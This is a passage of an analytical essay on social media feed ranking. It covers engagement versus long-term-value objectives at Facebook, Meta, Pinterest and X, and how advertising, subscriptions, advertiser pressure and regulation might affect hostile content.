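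In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced a larger change. Facebook would favour interaction between friends and family, and he warned that people would spend less time on it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes another motive, based on leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

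The new objective was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text. It then adjusted the points according to how well the people knew each other. In the scale that Hagey and Horwitz describe, an angry comment earned as many points as a kind one. Before the adjustment, a photo of a dog with 60 likes and one significant comment would score 90 points, while an attack on a political party with ten likes, eight angry reactions and four significant comments would score 170.

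In August 2018 Facebook's tests showed that people were spending less time on the service, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But the decline in comments had slowed, and the number of daily users had mostly risen. This supports Cunningham's claim that company leaders will accept some loss of time spent to retain users.

The benefits to users are harder to find. The new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5% compared with a holdout group. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. In Facebook's own surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse.

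Hagey and Horwitz also report several complaints that the change rewarded contempt:

- Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its news videos and its articles about animals and self-care struggled.
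- A Polish political party estimated that it had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the new ranking.
- Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to post them, but "you use what works".

These accounts matter because they concern what people post, which experiments on small groups of readers can't capture. But they come from people with an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may want to blame the algorithm for it.

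Data from outside the company support the same conclusion but don't prove it. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports that articles on divisive topics had become more prominent, according to the tracking company NewsWhip. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers a study in which engagement with local Republican groups' posts rose sharply, even though local Democratic groups posted more. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence, but those clashes would have caused many insults under any ranking. None of these sources gives the share of hostile posts that the same people saw before and after the change.

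The case still weakens the hope that a company will reduce contempt once it pursues retention. Facebook chose an objective that it presented as good for people and accepted that they would spend less time on Facebook as a result. The change brought more people back each day, but the company's researchers concluded that the heavy weight on reshares had made angry voices more prominent.

### Attempts to repair the new ranking

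Facebook's data scientists traced much of the harm to "downstream MSI", a part of the ranking formula that moved a post up if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 the company reduced the weight of this term for posts about politics and health, after early tests showed that doing so reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

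According to an undated internal Facebook plan, the extension mattered because the software that recognised political posts worked poorly in many of the countries most at risk of violence, so a change limited to political posts would miss many of them. The planners meant to judge the wider change by its effects on inflammatory content and misinformation, but also on MSI and the number of visits. MSI had begun as a way to bring people back and had become a target that constrained other goals.

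Demoting individual posts didn't always work either. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a rule that halved the score of posts Facebook judged bad. This was enough to move most of them far down the feed, but a few had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after being halved.

### Removing comments and shares from political ranking

Facebook eventually changed its ranking of political posts in the way Stepanov had wanted to change it more widely. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, announced tests in February 2021, after many users complained of seeing too much politics. By August the company was putting less weight on predicted comments and shares for these posts and more on predicted negative feedback. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it removed the boost for comments and shares entirely. Users in the tests reported seeing less content they did not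 find valuable, and Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022.

Facebook had some reason to expect this to help. A 15-day test in 2020 had cut views of misinformation 12% by ranking political posts partly on whether users would call them worth their time.

The results for the business were less encouraging. According to Social Media Today's summary of a Wall Street Journal report on more leaked documents, political posts fell from 6% of what users saw around the 2020 election to under 3%, but engagement did not rise. Respected news outlets lost more views than less trusted ones, complaints about misinformation increased, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022.

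Much of this may have come from a different decision, to stop recommending political content at all. According to an extract from the Journal's report posted on the Election Law Blog, Facebook first favoured political posts that users thought worth their time, but in late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board pushed for this much blunter measure. That rule removes a report on a rural clinics bill along with a post sneering at the people who voted for it, so the losses it caused are a poor guide to what Facebook would lose by demoting only the sneering post.

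*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), an independent study, confirmed part of this account. It used 7.9 billion reactions to posts by news organisations as a proxy for how many people saw them, and found that visibility fell. But the study covered news as a whole, much of which attacks nobody. Meta announced another change in its approach to political content in January 2025.

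### Facebook without its quality scores

Facebook also ran a long test in the opposite direction, giving a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality scores. The scores that made the most difference were those for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, users in this group were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

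A team that looked only at the first month would have concluded that quality scores reduced Facebook's impressions by 0.4%, and might have removed them. The two-year result, one of the few made public from a test this long, suggests that the scores eventually made up for that loss. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how much activity fell. Facebook also kept changing its ranking during those two years, so the test may not have compared the same two rankings throughout.

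Facebook saw the same pattern when it sent people only the notifications most relevant to them. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

### Meta's survey about coming back

Cunningham and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention, although several platforms had privately reported a link. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta offer some public evidence in *Retentive Relevance* (2026). They asked users of a large social media service how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this", and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries.

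Bakhshi and colleagues then tried to predict which users would come back the next day. A model based on users' past behaviour was right 78% of the time, and adding the answers to this question raised that to 83%. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the user's time, or whether it matched their interests, made no significant difference. Meta now ranks Reels partly by answers to a very similar question about interests. This result casts doubt on whether those answers help predict who will return, though they may still help Meta find videos that people enjoy.

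The improvement in prediction doesn't show that the right videos bring people back. Someone who loves the service will probably say they are likely to return no matter what they have just watched, so the answer partly reflects the user rather than the video. A live test avoids this problem because it compares randomly assigned groups.

In the live test, Meta predicted how each user would answer about each video. It ranked videos higher if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76% and lower if it was below 38%. After 14 days, visits per user had risen by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. On a service with a billion visits a day, that would mean about 300,000 more daily visits, with a likely range of 40,000 to 560,000. Reports of bad content fell by about 1.4%, and users tapped "not interested" about 2.6% less often.

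Meta therefore got slightly more visits and slightly fewer reports of posts, as supporters of better objectives predict. But the gain in visits was very small, and Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish any longer-run effect. People report posts for many reasons, including nudity and spam, so the fall in reports doesn't show whether users saw less contempt for out-groups.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a similar change at another short-video service. In a seven-day test, ranking by predicted answers to satisfaction questionnaires increased retention, watch time and satisfaction. The test was too short to show whether these gains lasted.

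### Pinterest

Pinterest, where people save pictures of things like recipes and furniture, has promoted alternatives to engagement more openly than most of its rivals. It helped produce the guide by Cunningham and colleagues. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, compares engagement ranking to showing people a car crash because they can't look away. Most of them, he says in a Social Media Today article, would say afterwards that they didn't want to see another. Pinterest lets users choose the skin tone, hair pattern or body type they want to see first. It acknowledges that removing clickbait means fewer clicks in the short term.

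Pinterest still pursues attention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* evaluates changes to the home feed by successful sessions, total time spent and the number of active users. Another Pinterest paper, *Save, Revisit, Retain*, reports a two-month test in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, that ranked posts partly by how likely people were to return to them after saving them. Clicks on saved posts within a week rose by 1.18%, and the number of sessions of at least five minutes rose by 0.41%. The number of people who had such a session didn't change, so the extra sessions seem to have come from people who were already having them.

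Pinterest's results show that more users don't always bring much more money. The company gained more than 20 million users between the second and third quarters of 2026, 17 million of them outside its core markets (Hutchinson, *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3*, 2026). Third-quarter revenue grew 12% from a year earlier (Engage, *Pinterest cresce del 12% nel Q3 2026*, 2026), down from 18.2% growth in the previous quarter (StockStory, *Pinterest (NYSE:PINS) Beats Q2 CY2026 Sales Expectations But Stock Drops*, 2026). The third-quarter figure disappointed investors, and the shares fell 14.2%.

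Pinterest's revenue in Europe was flat at $193 million while revenue per user fell by 7%, so the number of users there must have grown by about 7.5%. Meta's daily users grew by only 3% in the year to June, but its revenue rose by 28% to $60.8 billion (Meta, 2026).

Comparing Meta with Pinterest doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because Meta has far more advertisers and data, and Pinterest's new users mostly live outside the markets where it earns the most. Pinterest's growth does show that an advertising-funded service can attract people without much political quarrelling. But people use Pinterest for things like planning a kitchen, so its growth is weak evidence of what would happen to X if X demoted attacks.

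### Why short tests mislead

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how companies judge long-run effects. It reports on a workshop with 26 experts, including staff from 15 online platforms. Large platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year, each typically lasting between three days and three months. Social media companies can finish an experiment in less than a week.

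Retention responds slowly. On social media, according to participants, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size smoothly, the share of it that is visible after t days is

1 − 2^(−t/30)

Suppose a company demotes a kind of post that holds people's attention but annoys them. Each visit immediately becomes 1% shorter, but people gradually begin to visit 2% more often (both figures are invented).

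| Length of test | Share of the retention effect visible | Change in total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 15% | −0.7% |
| 14 days | 28% | −0.5% |
| 30 days | 50% | 0.0% |
| 90 days | 88% | +0.7% |
| 1 year | almost 100% | +1.0% |

A team that tested this change for only two weeks would reject it, although it would eventually increase the time people spend on the service. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, time spent was also down at three weeks but up by three months.

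Short tests also underrepresent people who rarely visit. A one-week test will include almost all daily visitors, but probably not someone whom a bad feed has already driven down to one visit a month. If a better feed would bring that person back more often, the test won't show it.

A worse service can look better for a while. When Microsoft deliberately made the search results on Bing, its search engine, less relevant, people put more effort into rewording their searches. They gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

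Most of the participants thought it rare for a change to look bad in the short run and good in the long run, or the reverse. They agreed that published research overstates the problem because reversals make interesting reading. Netflix reviewed 200 tests and found that in 95% of them, the decision made after two weeks would have been the same after two months. Two months is too short to reveal a reversal like the one in Facebook's two-year test, but the finding suggests that trusting a short test isn't always a mistake.

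However, participants named content quality changes as one of the few areas where reversals are more common. This helps the case for better objectives, because demoting clickbait or abuse is a content quality change.

Companies may also be missing some early losses that would later reverse. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams stop tests early when the results are obviously bad, and keep expensive long tests mainly for their most important changes. If a calmer feed reduced time spent by 2% in its first two weeks, the company would probably stop the test and not find out whether users later returned.

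### What companies publish and what they measure

Which results become public also depends on who releases them. Companies have more reason to describe changes that helped both users and the business than changes that reduced hostility but lost money. Leaks probably have the opposite bias, since employees are more likely to copy documents that alarm them. Sigerson and colleagues found little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time, even though the companies run many tests.

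Recent disclosures by YouTube, X, LinkedIn and Meta do not include a measure of contempt for out-groups. According to OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?* (2026), YouTube said in September that it weighs clicks, watch time, likes, dislikes, comments and surveys together, in proportions that differ for each viewer. X has published its ranking weights, and LinkedIn has reported that a new model raised time spent. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had led people to spend 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads.

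The changes with the best evidence of a commercial benefit targeted clickbait, tabloid-style videos, ad farms and needless notifications. These disappoint or irritate the people who click on them, but attacks on the other party may not, so a company can't assume that demoting such attacks would bring the same benefit.

Facebook's 2022 model of light negative feedback is the closest any of these companies has come to measuring the right thing. It reduced inflammatory posts and improved survey scores by 4.3% on whether posts led to useful political discussions. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for its effect on visits or revenue.

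## Whether who pays changes what is recommended

Almost all the companies whose ranking tests have become public depend on advertising, so their results can't show what they would recommend if users paid instead. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expect a shift to subscriptions to remove much of the reason to spread outrage. The shift would do this only if subscriptions could support a large service and a company that depended on them would choose a different feed.

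### Whether a subscription would pay

People tolerate many ads before they use a service less. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on 1,810 American Facebook users. For six weeks, a browser extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks, and then for about thirteen more, it hid nearly all ads from one group. In another group, it replaced ads with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else.

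The extension cut the share of ads in what people saw by 82%, but people spent only 6% more time on Facebook over the first six weeks, and the increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis. A second analysis, which gave less influence to the heaviest users, found a clear but small effect. The two analyses suggest that a 10% change in ad load changes time spent by 0.7% to 1.6%. A nine-year experiment that removed ads for a random 0.5% of Facebook users, on phones as well as computers, gave a similar figure.

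Badly matched ads had a larger effect. Over 19 weeks, people who saw ads meant for others spent 13% less time on Facebook.

The researchers simulated both advertising and a subscription, then divided the difference in profit into four parts by changing one thing at a time. In an example with invented figures, a service has 100 users. Half of them see 800 ads a month each, and advertisers pay $10 per thousand ads to reach them. The other half see 500 each, at $4 per thousand.

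| Change | Monthly revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | |
| Ads no longer suit the people who see them, who spend 10% less time | $450 | −$50 |
| All advertisers pay $6 per thousand | $351 | −$99 |
| Everyone sees 540 ads | $324 | −$27 |
| A fee of $8 replaces the ads, and 40 people leave | $480 | +$156 |

The fee brings in $8 from each remaining user, compared with an average of $5 from ads at the start, but the company ends up $20 worse off because so many people leave.

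In the researchers' simulation, advertising was slightly more profitable than a subscription, though the difference was not statistically significant. Advertising's main advantage was that the company could charge advertisers different prices to reach different users. Users as a group were also better off with ads, because a fee drives people away, which makes the service less useful to those who stay.

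The researchers also simulated a service that lets users choose between ads and a paid ad-free version, as Meta now does in Europe. About 17% of users chose to pay, and profits hardly changed.

These results depend heavily on an assumption about what people would pay, because the experiment didn't charge anyone. The researchers asked how much money people would want to give up Facebook for four weeks, then multiplied the answers by 0.05 to estimate what they would pay to keep it. Someone who wanted $100 is therefore assumed to pay at most $5. If the right multiplier were 0.1, a subscription would earn roughly twice as much and would probably be the more profitable choice.

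For the question of contempt, the more important limitation is that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues held content quality constant. Their extension changed only the ads, so the simulated subscribers read the same feed as before. The study therefore helps explain why companies choose advertising, but it does not test whether advertising changes what they recommend. For the same reason, the 17% figure does not measure whether people would pay for a calmer feed.

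People's tolerance of ads could also help a company that wants to show them fewer hostile posts. If hiding toxic posts reduced its ad impressions, it could show more ads per post. At the rates above, a 30% higher ad load would reduce time spent by only 2% to 5%. But the experiment removed ads rather than adding them, and people may react more strongly to an increase. Facebook could also raise its ad load today without hiding toxic posts, and the fact that it hasn't suggests that extra ads have another drawback, such as a lower price for each one.

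### What the models predict about the feed

In some economic models, how a service is funded changes the service, but the models differ in what the company can choose. In the model of harmful yet engaging posts, the company chooses how many harmful posts to show. It shows fewer when it is funded by subscriptions rather than advertising, because users pay less for a worse service.

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) also finds that users are worse off with advertising, but for a different reason. In its model, an ad gives each person a good or bad impression of a product, and some people trust good impressions too much. Suppose the product suits half of all users. Those it suits get a good impression 80% of the time, and those it doesn't suit get one 40% of the time. Sophisticated users know these rates. Naive users think the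 40% rate is only 10%, because they don't realise how much targeting exaggerates a product's appeal.

| Believed chance that the product suits them | Sophisticated users | Naive users |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ad | 50% | 50% |
| After a good impression | 67% | 89% |
| After a bad impression | 25% | 18% |
| Average after the ad | 50% | 61% |

The ad doesn't change what sophisticated users believe on average, so in this model it doesn't raise total sales to them. Naive users buy more than they should, and advertisers will pay to reach them. In the model's basic version, the company shows so many ads that sophisticated users stay away, unless naive users are nearly as well informed as sophisticated users. The seller also raises its price, which also hurts people who never joined.

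In the model, everyone who joins the service spends the same fixed time on it, and the company cannot change the content of the entertainment. The model predicts too many ads and overpriced products, but its content is fixed, so it does not cover hostile posts. It gives a reason to prefer subscriptions but does not support Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that hate speech is part and parcel of the advertising business.

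In the model of Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, the company does choose which posts to allow. Each user has a position x between 0 and 1, which measures how extreme that person's posts are. The company sets a cut-off, y, and removes everything more extreme. A user whose posts it allows gets a benefit of

αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

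- αx is the pleasure of posting. It is greater for people with more extreme views, and α measures how much greater.
- v is the pleasure of reading.
- (y² − x²)/2 is the discomfort of reading posts more extreme than one's own, if everyone between x and y has joined.

People join a free service if the benefit is at least zero, and a paid one if it at least covers the fee. An ad-funded company earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible. A subscription company wants the fee multiplied by the number of users to be as large as possible. If v is 0.32, their best choices are:

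| Pleasure of posting | Funding | Cut-off | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (α = 0.1) | Ads | 0.80 | Everyone from 0 to 0.80 |
| Low (α = 0.1) | Subscription, fee 0.21 | 0.46 | Everyone from 0 to 0.46 |
| High (α = 0.6) | Ads | 0.80 | Everyone from 0 to 0.80 |
| High (α = 0.6) | Subscription, fee 0.43 | None | Everyone from 0.66 to 1 |

An ad-funded company sets its cut-off at 0.80, where even the mildest user is just willing to join. A stricter cut-off would remove people without attracting anyone new. A subscription company is stricter when the pleasure of posting is low, because mild users have to enjoy the service enough to pay for it. When that pleasure is high, the company earns more by removing nothing and charging the most extreme third of users a higher fee. Subscription therefore produces either the mildest service or the most extreme one, with the ad-funded service in between.

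This result depends on two assumptions that many critics of advertising would reject. Nobody in the model is drawn in by posts more extreme than their own, and an ad-funded company earns no more from a user who stays for three hours than from one who stays for three minutes. If hostile posts lengthened visits and the company earned money by the minute, it would have a reason to allow more of them. Liu and colleagues also deliberately leave out partisan content, where users disagree about what is extreme, so their model fits graphic violence and threats better than contempt for the other party's voters.

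The rules of 103 social media platforms provide some evidence for the model. Only two platforms did not moderate content, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Across the sample, ad-funded platforms tended to have less restrictive rules than subscription platforms. Both findings fit the model, but the first rests on only two platforms, and written rules don't show how many hostile posts people see.

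The models' predictions about subscriptions differ largely because of their assumptions about who would pay. Charging should make the feed calmer if the typical subscriber likes the service but dislikes the abuse, but it could make the feed worse if the people most willing to pay are those who want to say what other services would remove. In an essay for the Wharton School, Yildirim, Zhang and Liu give Gab and MeWe as examples of subscription-based platforms that moderate less and appeal to free speech. These small services attract people whom larger ones have turned away, so they are a poor guide to what a paid version of Facebook would do.

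### Why a subscription service may also chase usage

A company funded by subscriptions has to persuade people to start paying and then to keep paying. People who rarely open an app are unlikely to do either. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a model of chat assistants with free and paid versions. In the model, free users gain experience with each ad-free answer they read, and subscribe once that experience passes a threshold. More experience also makes them less likely to leave. The company therefore wants people to use the free version often, even when it earns nothing from them at the time.

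In the basic version of the model, this incentive ends once a user subscribes. The model assumes that subscribers never leave and that the company earns a fixed fee minus the cost of answering their questions. A social media company differs because showing someone another post costs little, and one subscriber's comments give others a reason to keep paying. Its subscribers can also cancel, so managers are likely to watch how often people visit as an early sign of who will cancel.

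A subscription still weakens the incentive to keep people online longer, for example by prolonging a quarrel. An extra hour from someone who was going to renew anyway earns the company nothing, while an ad-funded company could show that person dozens more ads. But a subscription company still has reason to make people want to come back. If hate speech and partisan speech typically attract users, as Tom Cunningham reports, a company that depends on renewals might keep showing them.

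Engineers at a subscription-funded feed would find renewals as hard to trace to particular posts as return visits are, and might well fall back on ranking posts by predicted clicks and replies.

### Services with little or no advertising

Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, relies largely on donations and shows posts from followed accounts newest first. Bluesky has also grown without depending on advertising, and its users can choose among many feeds. If advertising were the main cause of contempt, these services should have much less of it than X.

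Counting hostile posts on each service would not show whether funding changes what is recommended, because Mastodon also differs from X in its size, ranking, moderators and users. Many people joined Mastodon and Bluesky because they disliked what X had become. Hostility there could therefore be low because of these users' tastes, or high because they are angry at the people they left behind.

The Bluesky experiment that Northwestern University described avoids this problem because it compared different feeds on one service. The engagement-based feed was more toxic even though Bluesky did not depend on advertisers, which suggests that engagement ranking can bring more hostility than the alternatives no matter who pays for the service. Ending advertising without changing the ranking might therefore do little to reduce hostility. Pinterest shows that a service can sell ads without filling with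 contempt, though its users have less to fight about.

A company could isolate the effect of funding by running two versions of the same service for randomly chosen users. It would judge one ranking team by advertising revenue and the other by how many subscribers renewed, and let each team adjust its feed for a year or more. If the second team's feed then showed clearly fewer attacks on out-groups, critics of advertising would have much better evidence than they have now.

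### Whether advertisers punish hostility

Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman, who study digital public infrastructure at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argue that ad-funded companies answer to advertisers and shareholders at the expense of users, and so neglect safety and pursue engagement at all costs. But a company that sells ads also has to care about what advertisers dislike, so advertisers can demand more safety than it would otherwise provide. Griffin (2023), in *From brand safety to suitability*, notes that scholars see the need to attract advertisers as a key influence on moderation.

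In theory, advertisers could put too little or too much pressure on a platform to moderate. *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2025) models an ad-funded company whose unsafe content puts advertisers' reputations at risk. Under some conditions the company doesn't moderate this content at all, and under others it removes more than would be best for society.

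X is the most dramatic case of advertisers leaving. According to MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026), Twitter took in $1,076 million from ads in the second quarter of 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought it. By the second quarter of 2026, X's ad revenue had fallen 66%, to $367 million. *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (Kirkland, 2026) reports that this was $83 million less than a year earlier but slightly more than in the first quarter. X now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. According to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*, SpaceX attributed a $595 million fall in X's ad revenue in 2024 to a "loss of advertising partners" in the filing for its stock market listing.

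Ad prices, by contrast, fell sharply in 2023 but a year later were 27% above their 2022 level, according to figures that economists have cited. If prices had stayed at that level, X would have sold only about a quarter as many impressions in the second quarter of 2026 as four years earlier. People may have been using X much less, or the price figures may be a poor guide to what most advertisers paid. X does not seem to have left most of its ad slots empty, since the ad-load experiment found that ads made up 11% of X feeds, close to Facebook's 13%. Either way, the recovery in prices doesn't show that advertisers had come back.

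It is also hard to say how much of the lost revenue was a response to hostile content. According to the MediaPost column, Musk abandoned most of the company's brand-safety efforts, sued some of the world's largest advertisers, and swore at the industry on stage. Some companies may have left because of the insults alone. If SpaceX's chief financial officer was right to credit a rebuilt advertising system for the small rise in mid-2026, that rise had little to do with content.

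Still, if hostile content caused just a tenth of the roughly $709 million fall in X's second-quarter ad revenue between 2022 and 2026, it cost X about 6.6% of its 2022 ad revenue for that quarter. Hiding toxic posts on Twitter reduced the number of ads people saw by about 6%. On these rough figures, a company in X's position could break even on a calmer feed by winning back a tenth of the revenue it had lost. But advertisers who left over abuse may not return when it declines, and hostility on X may not have changed as much over those years as it did in the experiment.

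X expects to earn more advertising revenue per user by offering "large-scale user engagement, real-time content" and AI marketing tools, according to Social Media Today's report on the filing. The company has not promised advertisers a calmer service as a way to grow.

### What advertisers can see and do together

Advertisers can't punish hostility they don't notice. In a September 2024 survey, 53% of US marketing professionals called social media the biggest threat to their brand safety, according to EMARKETER's *Marketers rethink brand safety by focusing on context*, which cites the survey. But EMARKETER analyst Paul Verna says Meta has always hidden from advertisers where their ads appear. In his view, brands took comfort in believing a moderation system was in place, whether or not they knew how well it worked.

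When advertisers object, a company can move the ads and leave the posts alone. X's software can restrict ads to slots next to posts it classes as brand-safe, so a sneer at the other party may stay near the top of the feed with no ad beside it. The company loses that advertising slot, which gives it some reason to rank the sneer lower, but it still gains overall if the sneer keeps the reader scrolling past ten more ads. Brand-safety software may also class a politely worded attack as safe, in which case the company doesn't lose the slot.

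A single advertiser has little power over a platform. Liu and colleagues note that auctions set the price of ads on Facebook and Twitter, so when one bidder leaves, another takes its place. Suppose five advertisers bid $10, $9.80, $9.50, $4 and $3 for a thousand impressions, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The price is $9.80. If the highest bidder leaves in protest, the price falls by only 3%, to $9.50. If the three highest bidders leave together, it falls by 69%, to $3.

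Acting together has become riskier for advertisers in the United States. X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association that had organised an alliance for responsible media. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* reports that a court rejected X's claim that advertisers had broken antitrust law by staying away, but according to MediaPost, the federation settled by agreeing never to organise such an alliance again. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission allowed two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on condition that the new company not join others in steering ads away from media outlets because of their political views. Individual advertisers remain free to choose where their own ads run.

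These changes leave advertisers less able to penalize platforms financially for hostility. A company considering a calmer feed would have to rely on individual brands to bid more for ads in it, and each brand has a reason to let others pay the extra. Advertisers that care only about an ad's sales may not bid more at all, unless calmer users also buy more.

### Chat assistants with advertisements

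Companies that run chat assistants now face the same choice between advertising and subscription. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have added ads to their AI products, while Anthropic has kept its assistant free of them. In their model, a company should attach an ad to an answer only when the ad earns more than the company would gain in the long run from an ad-free answer. In their simulations, ad-heavy services earn more at first but have fewer users and subscribers later, and competition makes ads less attractive still. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic has argued that ads would give it a reason to pursue engagement. Neither statement shows what the companies reward in training or which results they use to decide whether to release a new version, and a company that sells ads will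 earn more from a longer conversation even if it has promised not to seek one.

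## Whether one company can change alone, and what rules would alter

If one social media company makes its feed calmer, some of its users will move to services that haven't changed. Losing them may make the change too expensive for the first company to try it, even if all the companies could afford to change together.

### A two-company example

Suppose two companies each earn $100 billion a year from advertising and rank by engagement. Either could adopt a calmer ranking that would add $2 billion to its revenue by pleasing advertisers and keeping some annoyed users from quitting. But if only one company adopts it, people who enjoy the fights will spend more time on the other service, and $8 billion of advertising will move with them. The table uses these invented figures to show yearly revenue in billions of dollars.

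| | B keeps engagement ranking | B adopts the calmer ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps engagement ranking | A 100, B 100 | A 108, B 94 |
| A adopts the calmer ranking | A 94, B 108 | A 102, B 102 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $6 billion more by keeping engagement ranking, whatever the other does, so both keep it and earn $100 billion each. If both dropped it, they would earn $102 billion each.

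Let g be the revenue a company gains from the calmer ranking if its rival adopts it too, and let s be the revenue it loses to a rival that doesn't adopt it. A company gains by changing alone only if g is greater than s. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing in the example.

| Change to the example | A's revenue if B keeps its ranking (A keeps / A changes) | A's revenue if B changes (A keeps / A changes) | Result |
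|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 94 | 108 / 102 | Both keep engagement ranking |
| Only $1 billion would move to the rival | 100 / 101 | 101 / 102 | Both change |
| The calmer ranking adds $10 billion | 100 / 102 | 108 / 110 | Both change |
| A $7 billion penalty for engagement ranking | 93 / 94 | 101 / 102 | Both change |
| A 50% tax on advertising revenue | 50 / 47 | 54 / 51 | Both keep engagement ranking |
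| The calmer ranking costs $3 billion even if both adopt it | 100 / 89 | 108 / 97 | Both keep engagement ranking |

In the last case, the companies have nothing to gain from acting together. A rule binding both could still reduce hostility, but it would cost each $3 billion.

Real companies may be closest to that last case, with a smaller shared loss. When researchers hid toxic posts on three services, users spent less time there, but most of that time went to other networks. If every network had hidden such posts, the total loss of time might have been only about a fifth of what the three services lost. This rough guess relies on imprecise estimates and leaves out any rise in ad prices.

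A company that owned both services in the example would earn $200 billion with engagement ranking on both, $202 billion with the calmer ranking on one and $204 billion with it on both, so it would change both. Breaking up a company such as Meta could therefore make the problem worse. But competition can help if users move toward the less harmful service, as users who understand the harm do in Banchio and colleagues' model of competing platforms.

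Two companies might also reach the calmer outcome without a rule if each could watch the other. A company that went back to engagement ranking would gain $6 billion in the first year, but once its rival followed, it would earn $2 billion less every year after that. Going back would pay only if the company valued a dollar due in a year at less than 75 cents. But companies keep most of their rankings secret, so a rival might not notice the change for a long time.

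### When one company can change alone

A company can change alone when the new objective raises its own retention by more than it loses to rivals. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos seems to have been such a change, since watch time ended up higher. In these cases, the obstacle is usually that the company doesn't know the change would be profitable, and longer tests can establish that without any penalty.

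The same change to ranking may be profitable on one service but not on another. The rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge raised the time people spent on X and reduced it on Facebook and Reddit. X might therefore be able to adopt similar rankers on its own, while Meta would have more reason to wait for its rivals.

Jonathan Stray told Hendrix that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention. The first company to drop it completely would therefore probably lose users, even if its rivals did nothing to attract them.

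### Duties to measure and serve long-term value

In *Better Feeds*, Moehring and colleagues propose three kinds of legal duty for American platforms:

- Companies would publish the data and weights their rankings use, how they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics by which they judge their product teams.
- They would offer every user at least one feed designed for long-term value. Minors would get such a feed by default, or a non-personalised one if the company knew too little about what minors value.
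- They would run the year-long holdouts described earlier, publish the results and submit to audits.

Publishing results doesn't change what a company earns from either ranking, but it can show managers and investors that they have misjudged g. Publishing weights would also help rivals notice when a company went back to engagement ranking. Under the proposal, companies would disclose only which quarter of the range each weight falls in, so small changes would stay hidden. The proposal leaves out the exact numbers partly because companies may claim them as trade secrets.

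Most users would keep engagement ranking unless the default changed. For countries outside the United States, Moehring and colleagues recommend making ranking by long-term value the default for everyone. Such a rule would also bind rivals, so a company that complied would no longer lose users to one that still ranked by engagement.

The main objection is that a company could comply only on paper. Moehring and colleagues let companies measure long-term value partly by daily active use, which most already track. They acknowledge that a company could easily publish one set of metrics and judge its teams by another, so they want auditors to check. YouTube has told a court that its recommendations are "optimized for long-term user satisfaction", so it might say that it already complies.

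The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that outsiders survey users about regret, a check that needs no company data. In a 2024 Harris Poll cited in *Better Feeds*, almost half of Generation Z users regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their experiences online. But regret surveys could miss feeds full of attacks on the other side, because partisans may never regret them.

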